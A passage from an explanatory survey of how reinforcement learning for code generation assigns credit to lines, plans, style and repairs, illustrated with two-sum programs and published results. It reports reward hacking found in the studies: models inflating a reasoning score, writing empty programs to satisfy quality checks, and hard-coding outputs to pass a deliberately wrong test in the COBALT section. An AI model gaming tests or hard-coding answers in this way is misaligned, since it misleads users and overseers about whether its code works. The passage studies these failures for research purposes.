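*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later changed how the labels are made. It took correct programs and had a stronger model rewrite them one line at a time, sometimes preserving what the line did and sometimes changing it. The new line counted as good if the altered program passed every test, and as bad otherwise. For example, replacing `seen.get(t - x)` with `seen[t - x]` would give a bad line whose position is known in advance, however weak the model being trained. But the stronger model introduces these errors, and they may differ from the ones the trained model makes.

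Ye and colleagues report a pass rate 5.1% higher than with outcome-supervised training, though they also give the gain as 4.4%. Their main test set had 100 short problems. The line scorer and the outcome scorers trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring lines. They also found that some altered programs passed MBPP's original tests despite containing errors, so they had to write more tests before they could use the labels.

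Line scores can also turn part of a failed answer into a positive example. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes a method called VPPO, which uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step, then rewards everything before it and penalizes the rest. If the scores are accurate, VPPO would make the dictionary plan in the KeyError program more likely and the lookup less likely.

### When the crash is not the mistake

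RLTF's penalty assumes that the line where a program crashes is the line that needs changing. For the square-bracket lookup this is true. In this other two-sum program, it isn't:

```python
def two_sum(nums, t):
    values, seen = set(), {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if t - x in values:
            return [seen[t - x], i]
        values.add(x)
```

The function keeps one collection of the numbers it has already visited and another of their positions. It checks that t − x is in the first before looking up its position in the second with square brackets, which would be safe if it stored the positions. It never does, so when it finds the pair, `seen` is empty and line 5 raises a KeyError. The missing line, `seen[x] = i`, belongs at the end of the loop.

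The program stops one line too early, so none of its six lines is wrong. RLTF would still penalize line 5. Masking would change nothing, because all six lines run before the crash. The binary search would give all six lines +1 if any of the 20 continuations made the program correct by adding the missing line, even though the program as written fails every test.

Another fix is to find the position on line 5 with `nums.index(t - x)`, so penalising that line could still lead to a correct program, but it would discourage a sound lookup in favour of a slower one.

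Many real bugs involve missing code. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) used a collection of bugs from large Python projects, and 41% of the fixes for those bugs add code somewhere. Since a missing line has no location, the study counts the lines on either side of the gap as faulty. Of the 135 bugs it examined closely, 49 caused a crash, so an error report would not identify a faulty line for the other 86.

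Several studies have measured how far a crash lies from its cause in programs with many functions. A stack trace lists the functions that were active when a program crashed, starting with the innermost. In *DeepAnalyze* (2021), the innermost function was at fault in 67% of traces. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) cites a lower figure of around 40%, counting only traces that include the faulty function. Some traces omit it because a function can leave bad data behind and finish before the crash. For a set of Firefox crashes in *Locating Crashing Faults based on Crash Stack Traces* (2014), the traces covered 32 faults, and adding the functions called directly by those in the trace covered eight more.

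These figures concern functions in large software, not lines in a contest program. In a short program the trace will usually include the right function, but as the missing position shows, that does not identify the right line. Some error messages do not help locate the fault either. *DebugBench* (2024) gives the example of a function that calls itself with the wrong argument until memory for the calls runs out. RLTF's table assigns this kind of error to the whole program rather than to one line.

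### Comparing a failed run with a correct one

Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, look for the mistake by running a reference solution beside the failed program. Their method, EGCA, uses the first test the program fails and records the variables of both programs after each block of code. A second language model, the debugger, compares the records and finds the earliest block where they differ. EGCA then puts the program's whole advantage on that block and leaves every other token out of the update:

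advantage per token = A / (number of tokens in the block)

In one example, a program should find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list, but it compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. On the list 1, 3, 3, 5, it returns 4 instead of 3. Its run matches that of a correct program until they compare the two 3s, so the penalty falls on the comparison. RLTF would have no specific line to penalize because the program never crashes.

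For the two-sum program that stores no positions, comparing the runs would also find the right place. After the first pass through the loop, a reference program with the same two collections has stored one position, while the failed program has stored none. However, the method's definition skips the comparison for every program with a runtime error and blames the line the interpreter reports. An appendix limits that treatment to code that fails to parse or compile, so it is unclear how the experiment handled crashes.

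| Method | Square-bracket lookup (line 4 is faulty) | Position never stored (code missing after line 6) |
|---|---|---|
| RLTF's line penalty | Line 4 | Line 5 |
| StepCoder's masking | Lines 1 to 4 | All six lines |
| Labels from binary search | Lines 4 to 7 | No line, if a continuation adds the missing code |
| EGCA, using the reported line | Line 4 | Line 5 |
| EGCA, comparing runs | Line 4 | The block containing line 6 |

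Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B on APPS+ and tested it on two collections of short Python problems.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 65.4% |
| RLTF | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| StepCoder's masking | 78.7% | 67.0% |
| GRPO, blame spread evenly | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| EGCA, random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| EGCA, last difference | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| EGCA, earliest difference | 82.1% | 68.9% |

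Blaming a random block worked about as well as blaming the whole program, and only blaming the earliest difference gave a clear improvement. We would expect this if the improvement comes from finding the mistake. But HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain is five problems over GRPO and four over a random block, and the paper reports no repeat runs. EGCA also adds hints about the required algorithm to each prompt, which the other methods did not get. The masking scores exactly match those Dou and colleagues published for their complete system, so that row may not be a new run of masking alone.

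EGCA's results also depend on the debugger. With a 1.5-billion-parameter debugger, the trained model scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, slightly below plain GRPO on both. Only the stronger debuggers gave a gain over plain GRPO. These were a 7-billion-parameter model, which itself scores 84.8% on HumanEval, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with which the trained model reached 83.7% on HumanEval and 67.8% on MBPP. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge transferred from the debugger. Kumar and colleagues argue that the model did not simply absorb the debugger's knowledge, because the model trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter debugger scored well above that debugger's own 70.7% on HumanEval. However, the model already scored 78.6% before any training.

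The formula also has a problem with partial credit. EGCA's reward is the share of tests passed, so a failed program can have a positive advantage. If a group has fifteen KeyError programs and one list-of-slots program that passes nine tests, and all of them satisfy the hints, the list-of-slots program has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.9/16, or +0.84. EGCA puts all of it on the line that fails for negative numbers, so the update would make the bug more likely, which can't happen with an outcome-only reward.

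*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for interactive web pages that traces successes instead of locating mistakes. The paper notes that the code responsible for a failed click may be missing from the page, so the trace can't contain it. When an action works, the method records which functions run and adjusts the weight of their tokens, with less adjustment for functions further up the chain of calls. Neither KeyError program passes a test, so a version of this method for two-sum would have no successful run to trace.

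Moving an advantage to the right line also doesn't help when there is no advantage to move. If all sixteen programs in a group raise the KeyError on every test, their advantages are all zero, so EGCA has nothing to place on the lookup. RLTF's line penalty has no baseline, so it would still make the square-bracket lookup less likely in all sixteen programs. But the penalty doesn't favour `seen.get` over any other replacement, so the model still has to find the correct lookup by sampling.

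## Scoring the reasoning and the style of the code

A model that reasons in prose before it writes code usually states its plan in that prose, so a reward could include credit for the plan. The two-sum answer with the KeyError would then earn credit for its plan to use a dictionary, even though its program crashed on every test. Line-level scorers assess only the code. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score the prose and used its scores in reinforcement learning.

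### Learning to compare plans

Fan and colleagues had no large collection of graded reasoning, so they made one. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote its reasoning for each programming problem and then rewrote it in two ways. One rewrite improved the text by correcting errors, cutting redundant steps and filling gaps. The other introduced a subtle flaw, such as a misread constraint or a missing step. For two-sum, the flaw might be a false assumption that the list is sorted. Ranking the improved version first, the original second and the flawed version last gave three pairwise comparisons per problem.

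A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to give each text a score s by minimizing

loss = −log σ(s of the better text − s of the worse text)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better text leads by 2, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference between scores matters, so nobody has to decide what grade a piece of reasoning deserves.

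The scorer trained on comparisons picked the sound reasoning in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning. A scorer trained on numerical grades did so in 57.7%, and guessing would give 50%. Training on comparisons therefore helped, but the scorer was still wrong on more than a third of the pairs.

The scorer may also have had an advantage on this test, because the same 32-billion-parameter model wrote both its training texts and the test pairs. Accuracy fell to 55.3% when Llama-3.1-70B wrote half of the training texts. Fan and colleagues think that mixing two writers made the comparisons noisier. Accuracy could also have fallen because the scorer was trained on fewer texts in the style of the test pairs, although the scorer trained on one model's texts also did better on a separate benchmark.

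### When the score counts

The training reward has three parts:

R = format + outcome + (outcome × reasoning score)

The format term is 1 if the answer puts its reasoning and code between the required tags, the outcome term is the outcome-only reward, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A program that passes every test and is in the right format earns between 2 and 3. A failed program earns at most 1, because its reasoning score is multiplied by an outcome reward of zero. The KeyError program therefore gets the same reward as the stub, however good its plan is.

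Fan and colleagues tried two looser rules. One multiplies the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, and the other adds the score to the reward. The next table applies all three rules to two-sum, assuming that every answer has the right format and that the stub comes with the same prose about a dictionary as the KeyError program.

| Program | Assumed reasoning score | Full passes only (ReCode) | Weighted by tests passed | Always added |
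|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with `seen.get(t - x)` | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| List of t + 1 slots | 0.6 | 1 | 1.54 | 1.6 |
| Stub with a borrowed plan | 0.8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.8 |
| Dictionary with `seen[t - x]` | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Only the last rule rewards the KeyError program for its plan, and the model learned to exploit that rule. Within 50 training steps, the average reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Over the first 500 steps, both looser rules did worse than ReCode's, and always adding the score did worst. ReCode's rule protects against this exploitation, but it gives no reasoning reward to programs like the KeyError one, which were what made rewarding reasoning attractive. Learned judges can also fail in other ways. In the VeRPO experiments, multi-turn training with AceCodeRM-7B collapsed.

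A reward would have to check that the code carries out the plan in order to credit the KeyError program but not the stub with the borrowed plan. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o for this check when building their test pairs, but they consider strong judges too slow and expensive to run on every training sample.

ReCode's rule can rank correct programs. Suppose a group of 16 has four full passes with reasoning scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Under standard GRPO, the best-reasoned pass gets an advantage of +2.29 and the worst-reasoned gets +1.09, while the outcome-only reward would give all four +1.73. The twelve failures get −0.56 each, almost the same as before. If all 16 programs pass, the outcome-only reward has no effect, but the model keeps learning because the reasoning scores still differ. This is risky because dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score into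 a large advantage. An answer that scores 0.52 when the other fifteen score 0.50 gets +3.87, even though a scorer that misjudges a third of clear cases can't reliably detect a gap that small.

### What the gated score gained

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the 24,000 problems assembled for DeepCoder. Their comparison run used GRPO with only the format and outcome rewards. The LiveCodeBench counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

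| Training | Average of nine benchmark scores | Easy problems solved | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 23 of 41 | 2 of 53 | 5 of 72 |
| GRPO | 54.9% | 24 of 41 | 8 of 53 | 7 of 72 |
| ReCode | 58.5% | 28 of 41 | 11 of 53 | 7 of 72 |

The reasoning score added 3.6 points on average. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved seven more of the 166 problems, none of them hard. This is as expected, because the score counts only for full passes and so adds nothing when every answer in a group fails, which happens most often on hard problems. Answers also became about 23% shorter, so the model was not raising its scores by writing more.

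With Qwen3-4B, ReCode solved six more problems than GRPO. Most of that lead came from avoiding a loss on medium problems, where GRPO reduced the number solved from 17 to 12 and ReCode kept it at 17.

A sound plan can still benefit indirectly. In one example, the task is to decide whether a number is a perfect square. The model trained without the reasoning score left out negative numbers and failed the stricter tests, while the ReCode model dealt with them at the start of its reasoning. The list-of-slots program also fails to account for negative numbers. If a model learns to check for negative inputs on problems it can solve, it may also do so on problems it can't.

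Fan and colleagues also combined ReCode with CodeRL's four-value scale. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the scale alone solved 40 of the 166 problems, compared with 42 for ReCode alone and 45 for the two together. These gaps are too small to show that the rewards complement each other. The combination would also reward the KeyError program for compiling, but not for its plan.

### How often good reasoning comes with correct code

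The case for scoring plans depends on a link between sound reasoning and working programs. To test for this link, Fan and colleagues sampled 44,000 answers, 50 per problem, and had GPT-4o-mini judge each. They dropped about a quarter because the code did not follow the reasoning. Among the rest, programs passed 27.2% of the time when the reasoning was flawless and 23.3% when it was flawed.

The difference is statistically significant in their test, but it is under four percentage points. The test also overstates the certainty because it treats the 50 answers to each problem as independent. An easy problem could lead to both clean reasoning and correct code without one causing the other. Of the programs that passed, 62% had reasoning that the judge rated as flawed.

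The same count includes 8,376 failed programs whose reasoning was judged flawless. Some presumably resemble the KeyError program, with a good plan and a small slip in the code, while others have a flaw in their reasoning that the judge missed. ReCode's rule gives no reward for the reasoning in any of them.

### Judging a plan by the programs it leads to

*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels each step of a plan with the average pass rate of all the programs that follow from it. To produce these programs, a search tries several next steps from each point in the reasoning, writing and testing programs along the way. Suppose the step "remember where each number was" leads to the correct two-sum program, the list-of-slots program and the KeyError program. Its label is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or 0.63. The crash lowers the label, but not to 0, because the other two programs show that the step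 can work.

The scorer, which also has 7 billion parameters, reads the problem, the reasoning, the program and the results of running it, including any error message. Li, Dai and colleagues used the scorer only while the model was solving problems, to choose among candidates and find steps worth rewriting. They left reinforcement learning with the scorer to future work, so their results don't show whether a model could learn from these scores or would game them.

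As a way of choosing answers, it worked well. GPT-4o-mini wrote up to 16 candidates for each problem, and each scorer picked one.

| Scorer | Introductory problems solved | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B, for code and mathematics | 38 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| CodePRM | 54 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

A scorer trained in the usual way for mathematics, without the program or its test results, chose no better than random scores. The missing test results may not be the only reason, because the scorer also learned from all-or-nothing labels. But when Li, Dai and colleagues asked untrained models to score reasoning, those models also did better when they could see the program and its results. ReCode's scorer sees only the problem and the prose, which may partly explain its modest accuracy.

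*Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) argues against training a step scorer. In its experiments, test results combined with a language model's own critique guided the search for answers better than a learned scorer did. Scores for whole programs were also more useful than scores for single lines, since a single line contains only part of the reasoning. These findings, too, are about generating answers rather than training a model.

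### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Rewarding a plan can improve a program only if the program depends on the plan. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model was to give the same final answer at that point. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning or CIR, is

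CIR = average over all cut-off points k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens of reasoning, p_T is its probability after all the reasoning, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability stays at 0.9 from before the reasoning begins until it ends, CIR is 0 and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

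The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), indicates whether a reader could follow the reasoning to an answer. A second model gets the reasoning with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or sorting words. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and by the end CIR was below 0.1 on 18. On puzzles where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended by writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

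Reasoning mattered more where the model had more to learn. Both measures reliably rose on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a few worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight puzzles where both measures had been near zero, 64 explanations raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also improved accuracy. The other was to add CIR or SR to the reward. This made the reasoning clearer and more influential without lowering accuracy, but it did not reliably raise accuracy where the model started with almost no correct answers. SR also does not test whether the reasoning is right. An answer that clearly explains why it always returns [0, 1] could earn full SR credit.

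None of the puzzles involved writing programs, and a program gives a model more room than a one-word answer to work things out as it writes. The result is therefore a reason to run the same test on code, but it doesn't show that plans have no effect on code. Fan and colleagues checked whether programs matched their reasoning, but a match doesn't mean the program depended on the reasoning, because a model could decide to use a dictionary first and then write reasoning to fit. If programs don't depend on the written reasoning, rewarding it will improve only the reasoning, which may be why the programs got no better in the run where reasoning scores neared 1.0.

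### Credit for form

A style reward scores the form of the answer, regardless of the plan or the test results. The simplest kind checks the layout. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), which trains models to write the logic language Prolog, gives 0.125 for each required tag, 0.5 for matching the template exactly and 0.5 if the harness can extract the code. It subtracts 0.5 if the query is inside the code block, because this would cause an error when the program runs.

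A reward for the right layout helps because, if the harness can't find the code, even a correct two-sum function fails every test and the model gets no information about its solution. Once nearly every answer has the right layout, the reward no longer varies within a group and stops affecting training.

Static analysis examines the program more closely without running it. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the score from Pylint, a standard Python checker, by 10 to get a reward between 0 and 1. Pylint checks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style, so it can catch some errors that would crash a program, such as a misspelled variable. But it can't detect that the key in `seen[t - x]` will be missing, because the expression is a valid way to read a dictionary. Pylint can flag the stub's unused inputs, but it can't detect that [0, 1]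 is the wrong pair.

### Training with and without style rewards

Ouyang and colleagues trained two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each run used a single reward. The table gives the percentage of problems on which all three sampled programs passed.

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
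|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Code can be extracted | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Pylint's 13-point lead over tests on HumanEval may overstate the benefit of style rewards. DiffuCoder scored 65.2 when trained with the reward for extractable code, which only checks that the answer contains some code. Ouyang and colleagues show that this reward quickly rises to almost 1, after which the model can learn very little from it. A score of 65.2 may therefore be close to what DiffuCoder could do before this training. If so, the Pylint reward added about two points, or three problems, and most of its lead exists because training on tests that nearly every program failed lowered the other score. Scores from before reinforcement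 learning would show whether this is right, but the comparison doesn't include them.

Another of their experiments supports this. When they revealed part of the reference solution during training, the model trained with the test reward scored 68.9 on HumanEval, slightly above the result for Pylint without hints. With this help, tests became a good reward for a model that could hardly ever pass them on its own.

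*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) added a quality score to a reward that already covered correctness. It trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 200 Python problems, with and without the extra score. Correctness was similar with the score, improving slightly in two of the models, but quality improved. Human judges who didn't know which model had written which program preferred the program from the quality-trained model in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

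*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) found that a model rewarded only for quality, and not correctness, wrote safer code that worked less often. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, reports that optimizing for quality alone led to programs that were empty or contained only comments, which gave an analyser nothing to flag. It also cites a study by Skopin and Kotelnikov in which penalties from static analysis pushed small models towards shorter programs.

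### Style in an all-fail group

Adding the outcome back to the reward does not prevent this in groups where every sample fails. In those groups, the model may learn only style, just as it may learn only to format its tags when there is a reward for that.

Suppose the reward is the outcome plus a tenth of a style score, and a group contains eight tidy stubs that score 0.9 for style and eight KeyError programs with careless formatting that score 0.5. The rewards are 0.09 and 0.05. Under GRPO each stub gets an advantage of +1 and each KeyError program gets −1, and as with the credit for a clean run, a smaller weight would not help. If one KeyError program is replaced with an equally untidy program that uses `seen.get` and passes every test, the stubs' advantage turns negative. The passing program gets +3.86, each stub gets −0.18, and each remaining KeyError program gets −0.35.

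SecureCodeRL's static-analysis term could rank a clean stub above a correct program. Applying ReCode's rule to style would prevent both problems, because only programs that pass every test would earn credit for tidy code. Layout is the exception, since a model can't pass any test until it learns to lay out its answers so that the harness can read them.

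## Giving the model the error message

Training can credit the KeyError program's plan without a new kind of reward by letting the model read its error message and try again, as in VeRPO's multi-turn training. If the second program passes every test, the outcome-only reward applies to the whole conversation, including the turn with the crash.

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models this way on competition problems. The harness runs each program on a few public tests. If one fails, the model receives the failing input with the wrong output or the stack trace, and an instruction to try again. The conversation ends when the public tests pass or after three programs. The last program then earns 1 if it passes all public and hidden tests and −1 if it fails any. An answer without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2. The hidden tests are necessary because the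 feedback reveals the expected outputs of the public ones, which a model could copy into its next program.

### How a repair gives an all-fail group a signal

Suppose the public test for two-sum uses the list 2, 7, 11, 15 with the target 9. The KeyError program starts with 2, looks up 7 in an empty dictionary and crashes. The model then receives "KeyError: 7" and the number of the faulty line.

A group of 16 rollouts might start with eight programs that crash on the faulty lookup and eight stubs that fail the public test. If each rollout gets only one attempt, every advantage is 0. If each gets a second attempt, the model might repair four of the crashed programs and none of the stubs, which it would have to write from scratch. Four rollouts would then earn the full reward and twelve would earn the minimum.

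| First program in the rollout | Advantage with one attempt | Advantage with two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| KeyError program, later repaired (4) | 0 | +1.73 |
| KeyError program, not repaired (4) | 0 | −0.58 |
| Average over all eight KeyError programs | 0 | +0.58 |
| Stub (8) | 0 | −0.58 |

The KeyError program now ranks above the stub because it is easier to repair, and in that sense it was always closer to a solution. Most staged rewards ranked the stub higher.

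Under GRPO, every token the model wrote in a successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, in the first program as well as the second. The error message gets no update, because the model didn't write it. GRPO therefore reinforces the faulty square brackets in the first program as much as the dictionary plan or the second program's `seen.get`. A program that is right the first time gets no more reward than one repaired later, unless the reward shrinks with each turn, as VeRPO's does. If all sixteen rollouts start with the same crashed program, the updates to that program cancel out and the model learns only from the second programs.

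Gehring and colleagues used PPO with a critic that makes one prediction before each response. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a response's advantage is the final reward minus that prediction. Suppose the critic predicts −0.8 from the problem alone, which corresponds to a 10% chance of success, and −0.2, or 40%, after the KeyError. If the repair works, the first program's advantage is +1.8 and the second's is +1.2. If it doesn't, they are −0.2 and −0.8. The crashed program's average advantage is 0.4 × 1.8 − 0.6 × 0.2, or +0.6, which equals the rise in the critic's prediction. A correct first program always gets +1.8, so it is still better to write one.

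The list-of-slots program may do worse than the KeyError program here. If no public test has a negative number, the program passes them all, the conversation ends, and it gets −1 on the hidden tests with no chance of repair. Half of the problems in the benchmark's validation and test sets have only one public test, so this must happen often.

*MulFeRL* (2026) describes a variant that has the model revise its attempts only when every candidate in a group fails. It also trains the model to prefer each revision to the attempt before it, which counteracts the credit that a successful repair gives to the original mistake.

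### Is the second attempt just another sample?

A second attempt can succeed even without the error message. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 19% chance of at least one success in two independent tries. To show that the error message helps, an experiment has to compare retries that include it with retries that don't.

In a Stanford course project, *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, Yao (2026) ran that comparison on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yao used Qwen2.5-0.5B after some supervised training on solved puzzles. All eight answers failed in 59.2% of the groups of eight. Yao gave the model one more attempt at each of 800 failed answers under six conditions.

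| What the model received | Successes out of 800 |
|---|---|
| The problem alone, for a fresh attempt | 55 |
| Its failed answer and the specific error, such as the value it reached | 38 |
| Its failed answer and "The answer is incorrect. Try again." | 34 |
| Its failed answer and feedback on a different answer | 30 |
| Its failed answer and the type of error | 23 |
| Its failed answer, the value, the distance from the target and advice to search | 20 |

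The model did better starting afresh than with any kind of feedback. Including two smaller repeats of the experiment, fresh attempts succeeded 100 times in 1,300, compared with 56 times for attempts with specific feedback. Feedback that matched the failed answer did only slightly better than feedback meant for a different answer, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing the failed answer may have kept the model close to it.

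The study is small and its task is arithmetic. About 98% of the failures were valid expressions with the wrong value. Knowing that an expression equals 20 when the target is 24 doesn't show which operation to change, whereas a KeyError comes with a line number and the missing key. The model was also tiny and had no training in using feedback.

That last point probably matters most, because Gehring and colleagues found much the same in larger models before training and the opposite after training. They compared three independent programs with up to three programs written with feedback, on 165 test problems from CodeContests.

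| Model | Three independent attempts | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the models often returned the same program even after seeing the error message. After training, feedback raised the larger model's score by about ten points, or 16 problems.

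They also replaced the feedback with messages about a program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors, so they were using the content of the messages. But the chance of at least one success in ten conversations fell only slightly, so part of the benefit comes from trying varied programs. In another test, they trained the 8B model to write three programs without feedback, and it reached 10.9% instead of 16.0%. That run required three programs even when an earlier one had passed the public tests, which may account for some of the gap.

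The 8B model's score on independent attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. The model had learned to revise, but the credit passed back to its first programs did not make it better at solving problems without feedback.

### Practising one revision at a time

Training on whole conversations is slow because the model must receive the test results for one program before it writes the next. Gehring and colleagues used 288 GPUs to train their 8B model. COBALT, the method that Chen and colleagues compared with VeRPO, needed only four GPUs for models of the same size, partly because it records the conversations in advance.

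A reference model writes 16 conversations of up to three programs for each problem. COBALT keeps only conversations with at least one correct program, discards the easiest problems, and cuts the remaining conversations into partial ones, one for each turn. During training, the model receives a partial conversation, writes just the next program, and gets a reward for it immediately. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that a bad program does limited damage, because the next one can still be correct. They prove that this shortcut loses little performance as long as the trained model stays close to the reference model.

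For two-sum, the prompt might contain the problem, a recorded program that fails with a KeyError, and the error message. The model then writes sixteen new programs. If some fix the mistake with `seen.get` and others repeat it, their rewards differ and the model can learn from the comparison. But COBALT doesn't train the model on the recorded program, so it rewards the repair and not the original plan. If the reference model never solves a problem, COBALT discards every conversation about that problem, and the model is never trained on it.

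The reward for correctness has four levels:

- 1 for passing every hidden test
- 0.2 for passing at least half
- 0 for passing some, but fewer than half
- −0.1 for passing none

Chen and colleagues chose these steps because, in preliminary studies, a reward equal to the pass rate led models to keep producing partly correct programs. They give no figures for those runs. To the steps they add an improvement term:

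0.1 × (new pass rate − best earlier pass rate)

This resembles the change in potential from the shaping theorem, but the model trains on one step at a time, so no later step cancels it. A third term subtracts 0.9 for a badly formatted or repetitive answer, and otherwise adds up to 0.1 for longer reasoning and certain keywords. Finally, COBALT clips the total to between −1 and 1.

| New program | Plain pass rate | COBALT, after the KeyError program | COBALT, after the list-of-slots program |
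|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| List of t + 1 slots | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Stub | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| KeyError program | 0 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

The table excludes the reasoning bonus. Under the plain pass rate, a model that resubmits the list-of-slots program gets only 0.1 less than it would for a full pass, compared with 0.8 less under COBALT's reward.

Because of the clipping, a correctly formatted program that passes every test always earns exactly 1, so the improvement term and the reasoning bonus can only create reward differences among failed programs. If all sixteen new programs repeat the KeyError, only the reasoning bonus differs between them, and training favours longer reasoning.

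On LiveCodeBench, COBALT raised R1-Distill 8B from 22.7% to 31.7%, a gain of 9.0 points (95% interval 8.0 to 10.2), and Qwen3 8B from 32.3% to 38.5%, a gain of 6.2 points (5.1 to 7.3). These are scores after eight revisions, although training used conversations of at most three programs. The intervals account only for variation from sampling answers, not for variation between training runs.

Ordinary training would have produced much of the gain. Training with single attempts on the same problem set brought the two models to 27.7% and 34.7%, so practising revisions added about 4 points to each. When Chen and colleagues applied COBALT on top of this ordinary training, Qwen3's first-attempt score rose from 29.8% to 30.8%, and its score after eight revisions rose by 3.3 points. As with the 8B Llama model, most of the benefit depended on having feedback when solving the problem.

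### When the feedback is wrong

A model that has learned to rely on feedback may also follow it when the test is wrong. Chen and colleagues checked this by swapping the expected outputs of two public tests. In the two-sum problem, for example, the correct answer is "0 1" for the list 2, 7, 11, 15 with target 9, and "1 2" for the list 3, 2, 4 with target 6. After the swap, a correct program fails the first test because the expected output is now "1 2". The model may then change the program to count positions from 1 and fail nearly every hidden test.

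Chen and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. They counted the revisions that made a program pass both a wrong test and all the correct public tests.

| Model | Revisions that gave in to a wrong test | Correct at first | Correct after eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 38.7% | 34.7% |
| With ordinary training, then COBALT | 855 | 47.0% | 41.4% |
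| The same, with misleading feedback added to training | 85 | 47.7% | 50.5% |

The count nearly quadrupled after training, and more than half of the new total was hard-coding, where the program checks for the specific input and returns the wrong answer. The accuracy figures are less alarming. Over eight revisions, Qwen3 lost about 10% of its initial score before training and 12% after, while R1-Distill lost a smaller share after training than before. A stronger model can also have more revisions counted, because a revision qualifies only if it passes every correct public test.

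Larger commercial models had the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2%. GPT-5 started at 82.4%, rose and fell as correct and incorrect feedback alternated, and ended at 78.1%.

The remedy required no new conversations. Chen and colleagues reran the last program in a recorded conversation on swapped tests, replaced the real result with the misleading one, and added the altered conversations to the training set. They swapped only public tests, so the model was still rewarded for being correct on the hidden ones. For Qwen3, the remedy cut the count by 90% and turned the decline into a small gain, but for R1-Distill it cut the count only from 196 to 119.

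Qwen3's LiveCodeBench score after eight revisions fell slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to greater caution about feedback. R1-Distill's score rose by about one percentage point.

### The model as its own teacher

Training on revisions mostly improves revising, but users often want a correct program the first time. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses the error message to correct the first attempt directly. Its method, SDPO, uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student writes a program from the problem alone. The teacher, which is also given the feedback, computes the probability of each token in the student's program. This takes little extra time because the teacher doesn't generate any text.

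For each possible next token, the advantage is

A = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

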